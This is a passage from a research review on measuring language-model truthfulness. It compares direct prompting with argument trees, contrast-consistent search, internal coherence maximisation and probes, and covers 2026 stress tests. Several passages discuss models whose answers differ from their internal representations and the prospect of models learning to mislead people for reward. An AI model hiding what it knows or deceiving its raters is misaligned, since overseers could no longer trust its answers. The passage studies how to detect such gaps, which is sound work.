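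Another weakness of the 750 claims is that the true and false ones come from StrategyClaim, while the uncertain ones come from a collection of debate topics. A system could learn to recognise debate topics without learning when evidence is mixed. The training data had a similar split between sources. AVeriTeC's claims all come from one dataset, which may partly explain why accuracy was so much lower there.

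Some design choices also affected the results more than the choice between trees and direct prediction did. Replacing DF-QuAD with quadratic energy raised one scorer's accuracy on the 750 claims from 58.4% to 68.0%. Freedman and colleagues repeated the scorer experiments with a Gemma model, whose untuned direct answers scored 52.4% and 44.4% on the two test sets. The best trained trees scored lower on both, at 51.7% and 40.4%, and this comparison included no fine-tuned baseline.

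### What a fair baseline must match

A fair baseline uses the strongest model that has any role in the structured method, including models that only judge arguments or write training data. If the method starts from a model's score for the claim, that score should also be a baseline, with the same prompt and threshold. The method already calculates this score, so reporting it takes no extra work.

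The baseline should also use a similar amount of computation. For a tree that takes five model calls, a natural baseline is a majority vote over five answers, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, or one long chain-of-thought with the same total number of tokens. Counting only calls can mislead, since MArgE's judge rereads the claim for every argument. Price is a useful common measure when a system mixes cheap and expensive models.

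Prompt tuning is harder to match because researchers rarely report everything they tried. Ng and colleagues explored versions of MArgE on 200 separate claims from each dataset, but gave the baselines generic prompts. They could have put the same effort into wording the direct question. Likewise, if a method learns from 1,000 labelled claims, the baseline should be able to learn from them too, or at least use them to set its threshold.

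Finally, choosing the best variant on the test claims inflates its accuracy. Suppose $k$ variants are equally good, their measured accuracies have standard error $\sigma$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$ because the variants judge the same claims. On average, the best measured accuracy is too high by about

$$c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal values, 0.56 for two variants and 1.03 for four. With 500 claims, 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the best of four variants looks 1.3 points too good and the better of two looks 0.7 points too good. MArgE had four variants in which GPT-4o mini rated the claim, and its baseline had two prompts. The difference of 0.6 points would be more than half of MArgE's lead on StrategyClaim.

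Researchers can avoid this by choosing one variant of each method on separate claims. Freedman and colleagues used 150 validation claims to choose their scorer, but reported all three direct predictors without choosing between them. Comparing the chosen scorer with the best direct predictor on each test set therefore slightly favors direct prediction over the trees. The scorer beat the fine-tuned predictor on both sets, and its only loss to the predictor trained by reinforcement learning was on AVeriTeC.

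## Plain prompting against methods that use no labels

Debates and argument trees use text that a model writes, so a mistake in its answers can carry over into its arguments. Some researchers have instead tried to judge whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity.

A model's answer could differ from what it represents internally. For example, a model might repeat a misconception from TruthfulQA, such as that smashing a mirror brings bad luck, even if its internal activity marks the statement as false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model that learns to produce text people rate highly may make errors that raters can't detect. Future models might also learn to mislead people if that earned them a higher reward.

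Labelled claims reveal such errors only where people know the answers. Claims that people can't check are harder to handle, so researchers have looked for unsupervised methods, which use no labels. The simplest is zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model a direct question with no worked examples. It became the baseline to beat because, if reading a model's internal activity gives no better verdicts than asking, there is little reason to think it reveals anything missing from the model's answer.

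### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token as it processes text. It trains a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. The steps are:

1. Write each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For "Were Kepler's works once banned in Spain?", exactly one of the two texts gives the right answer. Burns and colleagues call the two texts a contrast pair.
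2. Run the model on both texts and record its hidden state at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train the probe to turn the two states into probabilities, $p^+$ that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ that the "No" text is true.

The training penalty for each pair has two terms:

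$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\big[\min(p^+,p^-)\big]^2$$

The consistency term on the left is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, the rule that written scores so often broke in Freedman and Toni's test. The confidence term on the right is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Some invented values show why CCS needs both:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
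|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.3025 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe could satisfy the consistency term alone by giving every text 0.5, and the confidence term alone by giving every text 0. The final score is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, so the fourth row scores 0.85, or "yes", and the last row scores 0.15, or "no".

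Those two rows have the same penalty, so CCS can separate the questions into two groups but cannot identify which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and kept the more accurate one. This favours CCS slightly, because random guesses on 400 balanced questions would average about 52% under that rule. They also describe a way to choose without labels, but did not use it in these results.

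### How much CCS gained over prompting

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two versions of zero-shot prompting. The plain version takes whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. The calibrated version moves the cut-off so that half the answers are "yes", which helps if a model is biased towards one word. Calibration needs no individual labels, but it assumes that half the right answers are "yes", as Burns and colleagues had arranged in their data.

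The comparison used ten datasets and about nine prompts for each. The average covers five models and leaves out a sixth, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1% | 68.6% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 76.8% | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
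| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

CCS beat calibrated prompting by 4.0 points on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much between prompts. But calibration, which just moves the cut-off, had already improved plain prompting by 4.4 points, about as much as CCS then added. Without T5, CCS's gain would have been less than 2 points. CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the probe trained with labels.

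Most of the questions in the datasets are about a supplied text, such as whether a film review is positive, so the results are weak evidence about recalling facts. The models are also very old.

Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS, using hidden states from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. When it used hidden states from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. UnifiedQA therefore seems to have given wrong answers while some of its hidden states still contained the right ones. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model rather than encouraged it to imitate mistakes.

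A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the conditions CCS imposes. Suppose every prompt mentions a professor's opinion on whether the answer is yes or no. A probe could give 1 to the text that agrees with the professor and 0 to the text that disagrees. Both terms of the penalty would then be 0, even if the professor were always wrong. The paper's experiments confirmed that unsupervised methods can pick up a prominent feature other than knowledge.

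The paper also found that CCS makes similar predictions to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired hidden states vary most and ignores consistency. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a version of PCA averaged 70.1%, 1.1 points below CCS, so the consistency condition may have contributed little.

### Probes and direct questions in 2023 and 2024

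Other comparisons used probes trained with labels. These comparisons help explain why a probe's output differs from the model's answer, but the labels give the probe an advantage over a direct question.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on general yes-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK):

| Dataset | Model | Direct question | Probe | Weighted average of both |
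|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

If models were hiding what they knew, many disagreements should involve a confidently wrong answer and a confidently right probe. Liu and colleagues label this pattern "deception", following earlier papers, but don't claim that the models intended anything. The pattern was common only on CREAK. On other datasets, the probe or the answer was usually uncertain, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. Each method also did better on some questions, which is why averaging them could help.

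On CREAK, the direct questions did little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template for each experiment and think a better one probably exists. Freedman and colleagues' pilot showed that wording alone can change accuracy a great deal.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correctly labelled answers and then asked it directly. The fine-tuned model scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. This suggests that the original probe's lead came at least partly from labels, not from access to the hidden states.

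Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, made a broader comparison across eight Falcon and Mistral models. They tested simple facts from Wikipedia, such as where Victor Hugo was born, and false versions with a different place or name. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each method ranked true claims above false ones. On this balanced set, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

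The trained probe was best overall. Written confidence came close only for the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. All other combinations of model and method, including those using a method similar to P(True), scored at least 0.1 lower than the probe. But the probe needed the model's weights and 54,000 labelled claims. On claims from another dataset, its scores fell by 0.15 to 0.31, to between 0.59 and 0.81. When weights or labels are unavailable, Mahaut and colleagues recommend written confidence or the probability of an answer word for instruction-trained models.

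### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, returned to prompts. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels a whole set of claims at once and looks for labels that fit together. For each claim $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the model sees all the other claims with their labels as worked examples. The score depends on how probable the model then finds $y_i$:

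$$U=\alpha\sum_i\ln P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all other labelled claims})-I$$

Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can detect, such as whether each claim is true. $I$ is the number of logical contradictions, and $\alpha$, which started at 50, sets the balance between mutual predictability and $I$.

The four example claims are that Kepler was born in 1571, that he was born in 1564, that Mars has two moons and that it has five. Their probabilities are invented. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

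| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × sum of logarithms | $I$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.80, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | −32.9 | 0 | −32.9 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.60, 0.20, 0.80, 0.80 | −128.3 | 2 | −130.3 |
| All true | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The correct labels easily beat the labels with one mistake. But labelling everything true scores best, because after three examples marked "true" the model expects a fourth, and the penalty for contradictions is too small to outweigh this. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly as it searches:

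1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, favouring those that are logically related to claims with labels. The search can also return to a claim and change its label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
4. If two labels contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
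5. Keep the new set of labels if the total score has risen. If it has fallen by $d$, keep the set anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. It is about 1.3 after 1,000 steps under Wen and colleagues' formula, so the chance of accepting a loss of 5 points drops from 61% to about 2%. Accepting losses early in the search helps ICM escape from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.

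Wen and colleagues tested ICM on answers from TruthfulQA with the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They fine-tuned the model on 2,560 labelled answers and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | about 60% |
| CCS | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9% |
| Fine-tuning on labels from ICM | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 92.0% |

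ICM seems to recover almost all the benefit of correct labels. This result so surprised Wen and colleagues that they repeated the experiment with the labels deleted from the data file. They also found that ICM did no better than guessing when the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, since nothing would lead a model to treat the sun as a measure of quality.

### Why the gain over prompting was so large

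In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for simpler explanations of ICM's success. A bare question may not make the task clear to a pretrained model, but worked examples can, even if their labels are random. On TruthfulQA, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 13 points over zero-shot prompting. Across the datasets, random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labelled examples.

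The prompt in the original experiments also ended with an unnecessary space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so ending the prompt with a space makes the model more likely to predict a number next. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and improved accuracy with random labels more.

A more serious problem with ICM's result on TruthfulQA is that the experiment used the correct answers to decide which labels contradict each other. Two responses to the same question had to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and different labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. London and Rome are both wrong, so they had to get the same label. If the model could tell that Rome was wrong, London had to be labeled "false" too. The model never saw the correct labels, but the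 method was not fully unsupervised.

Shrivastava and colleagues got similar results with bootstrapping, a procedure that needs less compute. The model judges some claims, uses its verdicts as worked examples for judging others, and repeats the process. When they removed contradictions between rounds, bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting. For TruthfulQA, they kept the original rule for contradictions, so the comparison on that dataset has the same leak.

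They could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. Without labels, a user would not know when to stop. When the training sets for Alpaca and for solutions to GSM8K word problems grew more than tenfold, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods gained less or collapsed.

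### The 2026 stress tests

The datasets in these experiments suited unsupervised methods because about half the claims were true, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature was more salient to the model than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed each of these advantages in turn. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, without chain-of-thought.

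They tested zero-shot prompting, prompting with randomly labelled examples, and bootstrapping. They also tested CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe, which is trained on labelled comparisons of numbers in the hope that what it learns about truth will carry over to harder tasks. Finally, they tried combining CCS with the easy labels and averaging up to 256 probes. They did not test ICM itself, because bootstrapping had produced labels of similar accuracy with far less computation.

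**A feature more prominent than truth.** Canavan and colleagues had the model pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, after adding a sentence to the prompt in which "a professor" gave one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense by less than 2. A professor's opinion is probably more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

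The results were worse on real political statements from PolitiFact. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method's verdicts matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were averages of many PCA directions, and these failed on a similar test with online comments. The prompt in that test asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapping gave verdicts that matched toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness.

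Subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" states can remove information about truth if the training data are unbalanced. If every training claim is false, every "Yes" text is wrong and every "No" text is right, so the two averages differ in truth as well as in the final word. The same problem should arise if every claim is true. On mathematics solutions, however, CCS and PCA did about as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced set, or better, but much worse with only correct ones. Canavan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

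A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. No other method exceeded 0.75 with either model. Zero-shot prompting doesn't use training data, so the imbalance couldn't affect it, but it was no more reliable at finding malicious commands. Performance was low even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the experiments, attributes this partly to irrelevant features such as length.

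**Claims without a definite answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as that the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental liberty. Ideally, correct solutions would get high scores, wrong ones low scores, and value judgements scores in the middle. To measure this, they calculated how much of the total variance in scores came from the mathematics:

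$$R=\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

Here $G$ and $P$ are the scores for mathematics and politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their means. Suppose half the solutions score 0.9 and half score 0.1. If every political claim scores 0.5, $R$ is 1. If the political claims are split evenly between 0.7 and 0.3, $R$ is 0.8. If they are split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is 0.5.

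Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 0.6 on this measure. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping ended up labelling every politically liberal answer as correct. A probe trained with correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did well, so the hidden states contained the necessary information.

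Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique, including prompting, performed reliably well on any of the three challenges, so the results don't show that people should go back to asking directly. The tests are also limited because they used older models without chat training and an artificial mix of school mathematics and political opinions. They also left out methods that fine-tune the model, though fine-tuning had produced ICM's best results.

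### Better verdicts and hidden beliefs

If a method that uses no labels beats a direct question, the model may have represented the truth but answered falsely, or it may just have had a poor cut-off between "yes" and "no". For example, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, which was correct for exactly half of them.

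A probe trained with labels on other logical structures ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. Simply taking the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887, so much of what looks like hidden knowledge was available without a probe. The model still answered "yes" when the conclusion was invalid, but favoured it less strongly. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81.0%, and giving the model four worked examples raised it to 81.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the two scores.

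A fair baseline for a claim about hidden knowledge is therefore the best verdict available from the model's output probabilities, with a good cut-off and a prompt that makes the task clear. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge as hidden only if a score that uses the model's internal computations clearly beats every score that uses only its output probabilities. Nobody can test every possible score, so in practice this means beating the best ones available. Villuri and colleagues report that *Inside-Out* still found a relative gap of 40% on factual questions, so cut-offs may not explain everything. But they also found that, when models write free answers, ten simple features of the visible text can predict correctness as well as a probe does.

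Even a method that beats the best prompt may detect something other than the model's belief. On TruthfulQA, truth differs from popular opinion but almost always matches what well-informed people would write. A method that detected expert opinion would therefore get the same score as one that detected the model's belief. The two methods would give different answers only where experts are wrong, and researchers have no reliable labels for those questions. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple unsupervised methods may fail in those cases if the mistaken belief is consistent and prominent in human text.

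Stronger evidence would come from data where the features most likely to be confused with truth differ from it, as in the test with the professor. A method that still beat prompting there would at least not be tracking the professor's opinion, though it could still be tracking some other feature that nobody had thought to separate from truth.

A model may have knowledge that its answers don't reveal even if a method that uses no labels fails to beat prompting. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's calibrated answers were 2.2 points more accurate than CCS. But a probe trained with labels on RoBERTa's hidden states was 15.5 points more accurate than those answers, so the hidden states contained a useful signal that CCS missed.
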